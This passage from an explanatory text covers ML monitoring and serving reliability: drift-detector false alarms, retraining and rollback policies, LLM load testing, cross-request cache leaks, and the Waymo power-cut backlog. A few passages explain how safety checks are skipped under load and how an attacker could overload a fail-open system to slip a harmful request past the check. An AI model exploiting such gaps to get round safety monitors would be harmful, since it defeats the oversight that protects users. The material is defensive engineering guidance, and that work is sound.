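Researchers disagree about how often DDM raises false alarms. Gama and colleagues found none on census data from a single date, which should contain no drift. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that DDM raised an alarm in 80% of drift-free runs at its default settings. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 data streams and found that DDM was slow but raised few false alarms.

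The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. On one of the streams that Iovine and colleagues used, DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but only 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. Developers should test a detector together with the model it will monitor.

### Detectors that compare inputs

DDM needs labels (the correct answers). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so developers look for changes in the inputs instead. Some detectors use a statistical test to compare recent values of each feature with older ones. Others train a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones, and raise an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

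These detectors miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as ABCD(X) missed label swaps. So does any alarm based on quantities calculated from the inputs alone, such as a fixed model's predictions and confidence scores. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in a test where the substitute measures did not change at all when only P(Y|X) changed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that no alarm based on such scores can do better than chance at detecting this kind of drift.

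Error-based detectors, by contrast, miss feature drift that does not raise the error rate, and when errors do rise, the alarm does not show which kind of drift is responsible. Oda's monitor addresses this with two classifiers whose task is to tell recent cases from old ones. The first receives only the inputs, and the second also receives the correct answers. If the second does better, the relationship between inputs and answers has changed.

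In 40 simulated runs, this monitor raised no false alarms, missed no drifts and always identified the type of drift correctly. Oda calculates that the true failure rate could still be about 9%. The monitor depends on labels arriving promptly to detect concept drift. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, the monitor detected the drift 2,300 cases after the change instead of 1,300.

### Measuring delay, missed drifts and false alarms

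Testers who inject a drift know when it began, so they can score the alarms against that time. Detection delay is the time, or number of cases, between the start of the drift and the first alarm. Testers set a maximum delay in advance, and a detector that raises no alarm within it has missed the drift. An alarm that does not fall within the maximum delay after the start of any drift is a false alarm.

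Suppose testers inject a drift on day 60 of a 100-day test and allow the detector 14 days to detect it. The detector raises alarms on days 20, 65 and 67. The first is a false alarm, and the second detects the drift with a delay of five days. The third repeats the second, and Iovine and colleagues do not count such repeats as false alarms. If the first alarm after the injection had come on day 80, the testers would have recorded a missed drift and another false alarm.

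The term "false alarm rate" has two common meanings. Cerqueira and colleagues divide the number of false alarms by the length of the test, which here gives one per 100 days. Iovine and colleagues divide it by the number of alarms, leaving out repeats, which gives 50%. The second figure depends heavily on how often drift occurs. If a detector catches every drift and raises one false alarm a month, half of its alarms are correct in a test with a drift every month, but only about one in 13 is correct in a service that drifts once a year.

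Average delay can also mislead, because it covers only the drifts that the detector caught. In a comparison by Iovine and colleagues, DDM had the shortest average delay, at 358 cases, but missed 80% of the drifts. ADWIN, which compares a model's recent error rate with its older one, averaged 405 cases and missed 30%.

Some researchers judge a detector by the accuracy of a model that retrains after every alarm. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) warns that this accuracy does not reliably reflect detection quality. For example, a false alarm can raise accuracy because the model retrains on more recent data.

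Making a drift detector less sensitive usually reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more drifts. Oda tried to adjust each detector on drift-free data until it raised no false alarms. Page–Hinkley, a widely used detector, then missed every drift in one group of streams. DDM still raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried. Developers should also choose a detector's settings on different data from the data used in the final test. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, and most detectors did better than with their default settings.

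### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a company checks 100 features every day at this level, it should expect five false alarms a day, or 150 in a 30-day month. If the features are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 100 features is then tested at 0.05%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. The company should still expect about 1.5 false alarms over 30 days. The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. In a standard test of an average, a shift has to be nearly 80% larger than without the correction to have a 50% chance of being detected.

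Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same census data, which has 14 features, so every alarm was false. Singh tested five detectors on batches of 50 to 500 records and ran each combination of detector and batch size five times. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 200 | 300 |
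|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI, which is popular in banking, sorts a feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share of the records with its earlier share. If a bin's share was e and is now a, it adds (a − e) × ln(a/e) to the index, and Singh's alarm went off at 0.2. With 50 records in ten equal bins, each bin should hold five. A bin that happens to hold two adds 0.055, so four such bins are enough to set off the alarm.

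The low figures for the KS test are harder to explain. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one false alarm on about half of days. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Perhaps the software applied a correction both times. That would not affect the PSI result, because PSI uses a fixed threshold.

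A detector that raises few false alarms may also miss real drift. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, but MMD did so on almost none.

### Choosing a response

An alarm may not reveal the cause of a change, as with the fall in recorded listening at the music service, and the right response depends on the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a sudden fall in younger users' visits to a website. The company can wait if a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors. It should retrain its model if a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, and repair the data feed if a format change has corrupted the records.

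Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose rules for this choice. Their system retrains a model only under three conditions:

- A detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the labels for the training period have arrived.
- The model's accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount, 5 percentage points by default.

If an alarm goes off but one of the other conditions is not met, the system alerts staff, keeps the current model and monitors it more closely.

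A retrained model first goes through a trial called a canary release. It handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until another 600 have labels. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupt (such as a sensor reading that may have frozen). To become permanent, the new model must also beat the old one by a margin on the cases that only one of them gets right. With 100 such cases, it must get at least 55 right.

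Sadeghian and colleagues compared these rules with six simpler policies on 13 data streams. A policy earned one point for each correct prediction and lost points for each retraining, alert and rollback. When the penalty for retraining was one point, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain at regular intervals or to retrain after every alarm. When the penalty was much larger, the rules beat both of these policies, and doing nothing, on four streams. On one of the four, they did so for penalties between about 162 and 1,984 points. The rules also avoided many early retrainings. On a stream with an abrupt drift, the system retrained twice before the drift under the rules, and 17 times when it retrained after every alarm.

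Adding the trial period to the policy of retraining after every alarm lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams, because it rejected many models that would have helped. It made the worst fall in accuracy smaller on only six streams. But the score counts all errors equally, so the experiment cannot show whether a trial is worthwhile in a hospital, where one bad update could do far more harm than many small errors.

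### When a response makes matters worse

An alert does not change any predictions until somebody acts on it. The alert-only policy came last in the average rankings because it made the same predictions as doing nothing and added the cost of the alerts. If staff assume that the alert has dealt with the problem, the harm may last longer.

Retraining on corrupt data can do damage. Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand from the temperature, and its data feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit for a week. A model retrained on that week learns that 68 degrees is mild. Once engineers repair the feed, the model treats 20 °C as 20 °F, a hard frost, and forecasts a surge in demand for heating.

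Sadeghian and colleagues tested a similar danger by adding unit changes and missing values to airline records, in a form that their input check would rarely catch. Their system rolled back about nine times per run but averaged only 301,518 points, compared with 327,337 for retraining after every alarm and 291,741 for doing nothing. They attribute this partly to their own rules, which left less data for training, and partly to the type of model. The corruption also lasted until the end of the data, so a model trained on corrupted records kept receiving more of them. The test therefore does not cover the electricity company's problem, which begins when the feed returns to normal.

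Retraining after feature drift may be a waste. In one of Oda's experiments, it used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. After a real change in the rule, the same policy raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

Rolling back to an older model helps if a recent update was bad, but not if the world has changed, because the older model is even more out of date. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that an automatic rollback can silently restore a model with the known faults that led to retraining.

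Their rules do not include a switch to a separate fallback. When the system is unsure, it keeps using the current model, which could be unsafe if wrong answers are dangerous. A bank could instead hold every large payment to a new payee until somebody has phoned the customer. But a fallback can make matters worse if it shares the main system's fault. A simpler model that reads the same broken feed, or learned from the same old data, may be wrong in the same cases and less accurate in the rest.

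### A drill for the whole chain

A drill tests the alarm, the staff and the fallback together. The testers run a copy of the system on recorded data, so that its mistakes do not affect customers. They start altering the data at a time that the staff on duty do not know in advance. They should first check that the altered data reduce the model's accuracy, as Sadeghian and colleagues did. They should also mark the altered records to keep them out of the live model's training data. The software can run through weeks of records in minutes, but the staff have to respond at their normal speed.

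Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments a day, and its fraud detector has made errors on 1% of the last 100,000. The testers inject the concept drift from the earlier example: the detector still allows the 50 or so daily payments of more than £500 to new payees, but 60% of them, or 30 a day, are now fraudulent. Customers take 14 days to report a fraud, and DDM then needs about two days of labels to raise the alarm. The drill might produce this record:

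| Event | Days since the drift began | Frauds allowed so far |
|---|---|---|
| First labels arrive | 14 | 420 |
| Alarm goes off | 16 | 480 |
| Staff identify the cause | 17 | 510 |
| Fallback holds its first payment | 18 | 540 |

The bank would gain little from a better detector, because waiting for labels takes up 14 of the 18 days. It could gain much more if each day it phoned 20 of the customers who make such payments. It would then hear of about 12 frauds on the first day of the drift.

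Retraining takes longer still. Sadeghian and colleagues estimate the length of a full cycle, from the start of the drift to the end of the trial, as:

L ≈ max(D, τ + 0.7W) + (τ + W₁/f) + (τ + W₂)

D is the detection delay, τ is the label delay and W is the size of the training period. W₁ and W₂ are the numbers of labelled cases in the two stages of the trial, and f is the share of cases that the new model handles in the first stage. With their default values, a cycle takes 6,390 cases. The cycle includes the label delay three times, so the bank would spend at least six weeks waiting for labels, and the fallback would have to protect customers for most of that time. If the fallback is a phone call, it also provides labels on the same day, which would shorten the wait.

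The testers should repeat the drill under other conditions. In one run they change nothing, to see how often staff act on a false alarm. In another they corrupt the data feed, to see whether staff repair the feed or retrain the model. They can also combine faults, because the response to one may block the response to another.

Sadeghian and colleagues did this with 2,266 corrupted records, followed by 500 clean ones and then a real drift. One version of their system banned retraining for 5,000 records after any rollback, and the ban was still in force when the drift began in all 30 runs. The other version lifted the ban after 200 clean records in a row, so in every run it was free to retrain before the drift began. Its accuracy over the whole stream was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the version with the fixed ban. The researchers built this stream to trigger the problem after an earlier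 one had failed to, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

The testers should keep timing after somebody switches the fallback on. They need to check that the fallback holds the payments it should and works on the altered data as well as on ordinary data. They should then end the simulated drift and time how long the bank takes to return to normal service, since each day on the fallback also delays honest customers' payments.

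## High load on the computers that run a model

Load is the amount of work that arrives in a given time. Too much of it can make a system fail even when the data are what its developers expected. A news story might bring a rush of new users to a chatbot, or a few customers might paste in entire books. Heavy load slows a system down, and it can also change the system's answers, mix up its users' data or stop its safety checks from running.

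### How one model serves many users

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill, then writes the reply one token at a time in a stage called decoding.

Large models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. To produce one token, a GPU has to read most of the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single conversation. The GPU can use the parameters it has read for many conversations at once, so serving software groups requests into a batch and produces one token for each request at every step. With continuous batching, a new request joins the batch as soon as an earlier one finishes.

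Each conversation also needs memory of its own. For every token so far, the model calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses again for each later token. The server stores them in a "KV cache" to avoid repeating the work. The cache needs this many bytes per token:

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The server caches a key and a value for each token in a conversation, for every key-value head in every layer of the model. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. That makes about 0.15 MB per token, or 1.5 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The model itself takes up about 16 GB, so a GPU with 80 GB has room for about 40 such conversations. After that, new requests have to wait, or the server has to delete a stored cache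 and recalculate it later.

Much of the evidence on load comes from two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. LMSYS announced SGLang's first full version on 4 December in *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026). Such programs save work by sharing memory. For example, agents send a model long histories that hardly change between requests, and LMSYS describes how SGLang reuses the stored cache for the part that stays the same. But if the software mixes up which memory belongs to which request, one user's conversation can affect another's.

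### Why delay rises sharply near capacity

The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles one request at a time. It can complete μ requests a second on average, and λ requests a second arrive at random. The mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is:

T = 1/(μ − λ)

To see why, suppose an arriving request finds N others in the system on average. Each request, including the new one, takes 1/μ seconds to process, so T = (N + 1)/μ. N also equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the time T that each request stays in the system. Substituting N = λT into the first equation gives T = 1/(μ − λ).

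With a capacity of 10 requests a second, the mean time is 0.2 seconds at 5 requests a second, 1 second at 9, and 10 seconds at 9.9. The 10% increase in traffic from 9 to 9.9 requests a second multiplies the mean time by ten. In this model, one request in 100 takes more than 4.6 times the mean, which is 4.6 seconds at 9 requests a second.

When requests arrive faster than the computers can process them, the queue keeps growing. If the computers can process 10 requests a second and 12 arrive, the queue grows by two every second. After five minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about a minute.

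Long queues also take time to form. A queue that starts empty takes about 40 seconds to approach its average length at 9 requests a second, but more than an hour at 9.9. A ten-minute test at 9.9 would therefore make the server look much faster than it is.

The formula assumes that service times vary at random in a particular way and that the server doesn't process requests in batches. A GPU server can add conversations to a batch with little delay at first, but it slows down as the batch grows and memory fills. Its capacity also depends on what people send, because a long document takes more time and memory than a short question. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the exact delay on a GPU server, but such servers also slow down sharply near capacity.

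### Running a load test

Suppose a company has a customer-service chatbot and expects at most 6 requests a second. Its testers set two thresholds: 99% of replies must start within 5 seconds, and every reply must get a safety check before it is sent. They then test a copy of the system in five phases.

| Phase | Load | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 requests a second for 10 minutes | Normal speed and normal answers |
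| Ramp | One more request a second every 10 minutes, until a threshold fails | The breaking point |
| Burst | A jump from 3 to 15 a second for 2 minutes | The response to a sudden surge |
| Soak | 6 a second for 12 hours | Whether faults build up slowly, as when software never frees some of its memory |
| Recovery | Back to 3 a second after the burst and after the soak | How long the system takes to return to normal |

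The testers can calculate how long recovery should take. If the server handles 10 requests a second, a burst of 15 a second for 120 seconds leaves a backlog of (15 − 10) × 120 = 600 requests. If requests then arrive at 3 a second, the server can work through 7 a second of the backlog and should clear it in about 86 seconds. If recovery takes an hour, something is keeping the server overloaded.

The program that generates the traffic should send requests on a fixed schedule, without waiting for replies. If it instead simulates 50 users who each wait for a reply before asking again, it sends fewer requests as the server slows down. It also never has more than 50 requests in progress, so the test may never reach the server's breaking point. The testers should also repeat the ramp with longer prompts, since a server that can handle 10 short questions a second might handle only one prompt the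 length of a long report in that time.

Besides measuring speed, the testers should ask some questions with known answers throughout the test and log whether each safety check ran. They can also put a different code word in every simulated conversation and search the replies in all the other conversations for it. If a code word turns up in another conversation's reply, the server has leaked one user's text to another.

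Tests that add load slowly can underestimate the harm a sudden surge would do. Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiLO*, describe how Microsoft tests the data centres behind its search engine, Bing, by slowly adding artificial traffic until the load is about twice the usual peak. In two such tests under an older system of protections, the relevance of search results fell by no more than about 0.05 points on Bing's scale. In a real incident under similar protections, a spike of less than ten minutes led to a fall of 1.11 points. A new feature had increased the number of calls to a shared model. The feature had passed its trial on a small fraction of traffic, where there was enough capacity. The researchers consider real surges more representative than their own capacity tests.

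### Answers that arrive too late

If a system has a deadline, a slow answer can change what the system does. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied simulated laboratories in which a language model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If the answer is late, the laboratory rejects the sample by default.

In one test, Qwen3-8B ran on a single GPU and received bursts of simultaneous requests. When the burst size rose from 8 to 56, the server produced three times as many tokens a second in total, but each answer came out at roughly half the speed and many started later. A 45-second deadline now left time for about 600 tokens instead of 1,500. The share of answers with step-by-step reasoning that met the deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The larger burst produced far fewer useful answers despite having seven times as many requests, so an operator who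 watched only total output would have wrongly thought the server was doing better.

The late answers may also be the most valuable ones, because a model tends to reason for longer when the decision is hard. Suppose that half of all answers arrive on time and that an answer is worth 0.2 more than the fallback on average. The obvious estimate of the benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the real benefit is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In general, the estimate is too high by:

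t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on)

Here t is the share of answers that arrive on time, and v_late and v_on are the average values of late and on-time answers. The formula assumes that every answer is valid.

Barazandeh and colleagues measured this gap with Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, on 1,200 new decisions. They scored each decision 1 for accepting a good sample, −1 for accepting a bad one and roughly 0 for rejecting. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late reasoned answers averaged about 0.25 and on-time ones about 0.05. This separate experiment used a short deadline and no added load, so it does not show how much value the bursts destroyed. The tasks were also artificial. Still, a load test for a system with deadlines should score the action the system finally takes, including the fallback.

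The fallback here is to reject the sample, which is usually safe because it harms nobody. If the fallback were to continue operating, the same delay would cause unsafe failures.

### Different answers in different batches

Load can also change an answer that arrives on time. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Serving software may use a different order for a large batch of requests than for a small one. Usually this makes no visible difference. But if a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with "Sorry" or "Sure", a tiny change can determine whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer.

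In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave the same prompts to three small models under different batch conditions, with deliberate randomness turned off, to measure how often the results changed. Some prompts tested safety, such as requests for harmful instructions, and others were ordinary exam questions. An automatic scorer found that the result changed on 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of ordinary ones. A reviewer then read 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

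In a larger study of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety results changed about as often as ordinary ones. Models went from answering to refusing 159 times and from refusing to answering 81 times. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often its wording changed between batch conditions, with a correlation of 0.909. A developer can measure these wording changes with few resources before running a full safety test.

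Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's answers. He found no overall effect, but the test could detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more, many times the corrected rate. He confirmed in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 answers that changed, 28 became less safe, the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models.

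The cause of these changes is clearer than their direction. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed before. With standard vLLM, 22 changed again, but none did with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. That result is still compatible with a rate of about 5% among such cases, but these cases were already known to be sensitive, so the rate for ordinary prompts should be far lower.

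These effects are small, and large commercial models may behave differently. But at a rate of 0.16%, a service that receives a million harmful requests could respond differently to 1,600 of them. Developers should run their safety tests on the same software they will use for real customers, and batch requests in the same way, because results from testing one prompt at a time may not carry over exactly.

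### Leaks, stalls and crashes

Faults in the serving software can do much more damage than rounding, which affects the last digits of a number. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for such faults with a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of varied inputs and watches for failures. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, varies the timing and combination of many valid requests, whereas an ordinary fuzzer varies the content of a single input.

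GRIEF starts with a timed list of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. It moves, adds or deletes events, or joins parts of two lists, then runs the new list on a live server. It keeps lists that cause unusual behaviour and alters them further. One method uses one list to fill the server's cache and then applies heavy traffic from another, because faults in memory sharing are more likely when space is short.

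A strange reply may be due to harmless rounding, so GRIEF repeats the requests under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It reports a fault if the original token was much less likely than the new one, and ignores the difference if the original was nearly as likely.

In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang with a very small model, the researchers found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the programs' developers confirmed 10. Their breakdown by type covers 13:

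- Seven corrupted the server's memory or failed to keep requests apart. In one case, a user received a wrong value copied from somebody else's request.
- Four let one user's requests slow down other people's. The worst multiplied the wait for the first token by 1,361 and then stopped the other users' replies completely. The server stayed on and reported no error.
- Two crashed or froze the server. One crash came some time after the requests that had caused it, so the server's log showed normal replies in between.

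All these faults arose from requests that the server accepts as valid. The study does not show how often such faults affect real users. GRIEF would also probably miss many of the changed refusals that Kadadekar studied, because it is designed to ignore near ties, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

Cloudflare, an internet services company, had a leak of this kind in live use. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), a German trade report, gives the details. Cloudflare had set the model GLM-5.3 to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the GPUs that processed the prompts had room for only 681,280. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 replies to longer prompts contained text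 from other customers' requests.

According to KIberblick, the company knew about the gap before launch but assumed that SGLang would reject any prompt that was too long, which would have been a safe failure. Instead, the software kept running with memory that still held other people's data, because serving programs usually overwrite old caches without erasing them. Cloudflare's tests checked status codes, which show whether a server accepted a request but not whose text is in the reply. An outside security researcher reported the problem. A single oversized prompt was enough to cause it, so a load test should increase the size of requests as well as their number, and somebody should inspect the replies.

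### Safety checks that stop running

Many services use a second model or program to check each request or reply. Under heavy load, that check competes with the main model for time and memory.

*Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), podcast notes from AI in Testing Daily, summarises load tests from Project Iris, a November 2026 release by SGLang's developers and Reflection AI. With 64 concurrent users, the server missed 18.38% of its safety checks when it cleaned up memory in the standard way. With protected memory, it produced 59.95 million tokens over six hours without missing a check.

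This is probably because the check depends on the stored conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system of this type at Anthropic. After each reply, the server adds a short instruction that asks the model, Claude, to assess the conversation. This takes little compute because the conversation is still in the KV cache. If a busy server has already deleted the cache to make room for other conversations, it must either process the whole conversation again or skip the check.

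Protecting the cache until the check has finished solves this problem, but it leaves less room for new conversations, so they start queuing sooner. This is usually the better way to fail because the delay is visible. The six-hour result is encouraging, but it comes from the software's developers, and one steady run doesn't test a sudden burst or a crash of the checking program.

The average of 18.38% could also hide a worse problem. If the server deletes the longest conversations first because they take up the most memory, the missed checks would mostly be in those conversations, where a user has had more time to steer the model towards something harmful. A developer should record which checks the server missed as well as how many.

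### Shedding load

The most direct response to overload is load shedding, which means rejecting some requests early so that the server can handle the rest. Suppose 12 requests a second arrive at a server with a capacity of 10. If it accepts them all, the wait grows without limit. If it immediately rejects a quarter, 9 a second remain and the mean response time is 1 second.

Operators usually drop the least important requests first. Risvik and colleagues describe how WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, puts logins and payments ahead of instant messages. When a server's queue grows too long, the server signals to the programs that call it which requests to hold back, so that they do not send requests it would reject.

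A circuit breaker protects a failing service by temporarily stopping callers from sending it requests. For example, if half of the last 100 calls to a model have failed, the calling program might stop sending requests for 30 seconds and use a stored answer instead. It then sends one trial request and, if that succeeds, goes back to sending requests as normal.

Another option is to switch to a smaller model or one that needs less computation. Some services choose between a lighter and a heavier model for each request, but Bing always uses the heavier one in normal conditions and switches to lighter versions only under overload. Operators should run their safety tests on the backup as well, because a smaller model may be worse at recognising harmful requests and will be in use when nobody has time to watch it closely. Passing conversations to staff has limits too, because staff also have queues.

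These measures matter most when an overload outlasts its cause. Suppose a server that can handle 10 requests a second normally receives 8, and a brief surge leaves 200 waiting. Each reply now takes at least 20 seconds. If users' apps give up after 15 seconds and send the request once more, the server receives 16 requests a second, 8 new and 8 repeated, even after the surge is over. It then spends much of its time on replies that nobody is waiting for. To break the cycle, the server can discard expired requests, and the apps can wait longer before each new attempt.

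Bing's incident also outlasted its cause. The spike ended in less than ten minutes, but the share of repeated searches that returned identical results fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover. The overloaded model service had protected itself and stayed available, but the programs that used it kept calling, which caused delays and errors elsewhere. The relevance of results fluctuated for another two days, until engineers reduced the extra calls.

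### HiLO and states tested in advance

When each service protects itself from overload separately, the product can end up in a combination of service levels that nobody has tested. Ten services with three levels each have 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations. Microsoft's HiLO (High Load Optimizer) instead moves all the services together between a few combinations chosen in advance.

Each service reports a load factor, a number that rises with its risk of overload. This number might be based on the length of a queue or how busy a GPU is. Every two minutes, HiLO combines the load factors and selects one of six product states for Bing's web search, from L0 (full service) to L5 (the most reduced). Each state sets the level of reduction for every service. In L2, for instance, one service might be at its second level and another at its first.

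Engineers build the states in three steps. The team behind each service lists the work the service could skip, then measures how much capacity skipping it would save and how much it would lower quality. Teams whose services depend on each other then agree on joint changes, such as sending fewer documents to a ranking model. Finally, the owners of the product combine these reductions into states and test each state end to end. A state that passes goes to 0.5% of real users for one to three days, then to 1% and 5%.

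One ranking model shows why gradual reductions are useful. In state L5, other services make about 29% fewer calls to it, which lowers relevance by 0.1 to 0.25 points. Skipping the model altogether would lower relevance by far more than 0.5 points, the most Bing allows during an overload. Microsoft has also tested a version with fewer layers, which cuts the model's delay by about 12%, but has not yet put it into live use.

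In January 2026, HiLO handled nine surges of real traffic, lasting from about ten minutes to three hours. In the largest surge, traffic reached 2.38 times the usual peak and relevance fell by 0.425 points. The fall in relevance stayed within the 0.5-point limit in every surge, and availability stayed above Microsoft's target of 99.95%. Bing spent less time in a reduced state than in overload because it had some spare capacity.

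HiLO worked less smoothly when Microsoft took a large US data centre offline for more than 30 hours and sent its traffic to two others. One of these had too little capacity for a GPU model. HiLO reduced the service and the load fell, but when HiLO restored the service, the overload returned. This cycle repeated for hours, until engineers added capacity. Operators can make HiLO wait longer before it restores full service, but Microsoft prefers to try restoring it early because reduced service costs it revenue. Relevance still fell by no more than 0.38 points.

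This is good evidence that prepared states can work in a very large service, though it comes from Microsoft's own engineers. By the calculation used earlier for photographs of cheques, nine successes out of nine are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%. Under HiLO, relevance fell by only 0.14 points in a later overload caused by a model, compared with 1.11 in the earlier incident, but this comparison is loose because the two events differed in place, length and traffic level.

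HiLO cannot react to a burst that ends within its two-minute cycle, so each service keeps its own protections and applies whichever level is stricter. The same protections take over if HiLO fails. Microsoft's main measures cover availability, relevance, consistency, recovery and capacity. A chatbot would also need, at least, a measure of the share of replies that have passed a safety check. Otherwise its engineers could approve a state that saves capacity by skipping the check.

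### Whether to refuse when safety checks cannot keep up

If a check does not finish in time, a system can "fail open" and release the reply, or "fail closed" and hold it back. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests in a busy hour and fails to finish 18.38% of its checks in time, as in the Iris test, leaving 1,838 replies unchecked. Suppose also that one reply in 1,000 is seriously harmful and the check catches 90% of those. Failing open would then release about 1.7 harmful replies that the check would have stopped, while failing closed would hold back all 1,838 replies.

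On these figures, failing closed is better if one harmful reply does more damage than about 1,100 refusals. Working instructions for a weapon easily meet that threshold, but a rude joke probably doesn't. Refusals also do more harm if some of the people refused need urgent help.

The calculation assumes that harmful requests are as common during an overload as at other times. This may be wrong, because an attacker can flood a system that fails open and then send the request that the check would have blocked. If the system fails closed, an attacker can shut down the service for everyone by overloading the check. An operator can limit that damage by capping the number of requests from each account.

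How long a check can be delayed under high load also depends on its purpose. Anthropic's self-assessment runs after the reply, so it helps staff find misuse rather than prevent a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Such a check can wait an hour in a queue without much harm, as long as the server saves the conversation and the check eventually runs. If a check is meant to stop an agent from making a wrongful bank transfer, the system should hold the transfer until the check has run, because a late payment is much easier to fix than a stolen one.

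The operator can often avoid the choice by using less computation per message. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash moderates millions of messages a day. Fast, simple models handle the obvious cases, and only the rest go to a slower language model. Suppose a language model can check 10 messages a second and 9.9 arrive. The queue formula then gives a mean time of 10 seconds. If a simple model handles 80% of the messages, about 2 a second remain and the mean time falls to about 0.12 seconds. The simple model will make some mistakes, so testers need to count the harmful messages that it clears.

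The operator can also limit new conversations to the number the checks can handle. In a system like HiLO, the checking program would report its own load factor, and the product would reduce its optional features before the checks fell behind. To test this, the developers can slow down only the checking program while the main model runs at full speed. They should then count the replies that went out before their checks had finished, and allow none where the checks are meant to block serious harm.

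## Overload of the human fallback: the San Francisco power cut

Many AI systems fall back on people, who can also be overloaded. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross dark junctions by themselves, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe. That evening the staff fell behind on these requests, and cars stood still in traffic while waiting for an answer.

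### Cars waiting at dark junctions

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Some cars also sent requests to remote assistance staff, who give advice but do not steer. The requests came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog, which added to the congestion.

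Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid driverless rides. San Francisco replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
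| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests to staff rise far above the usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stationary Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
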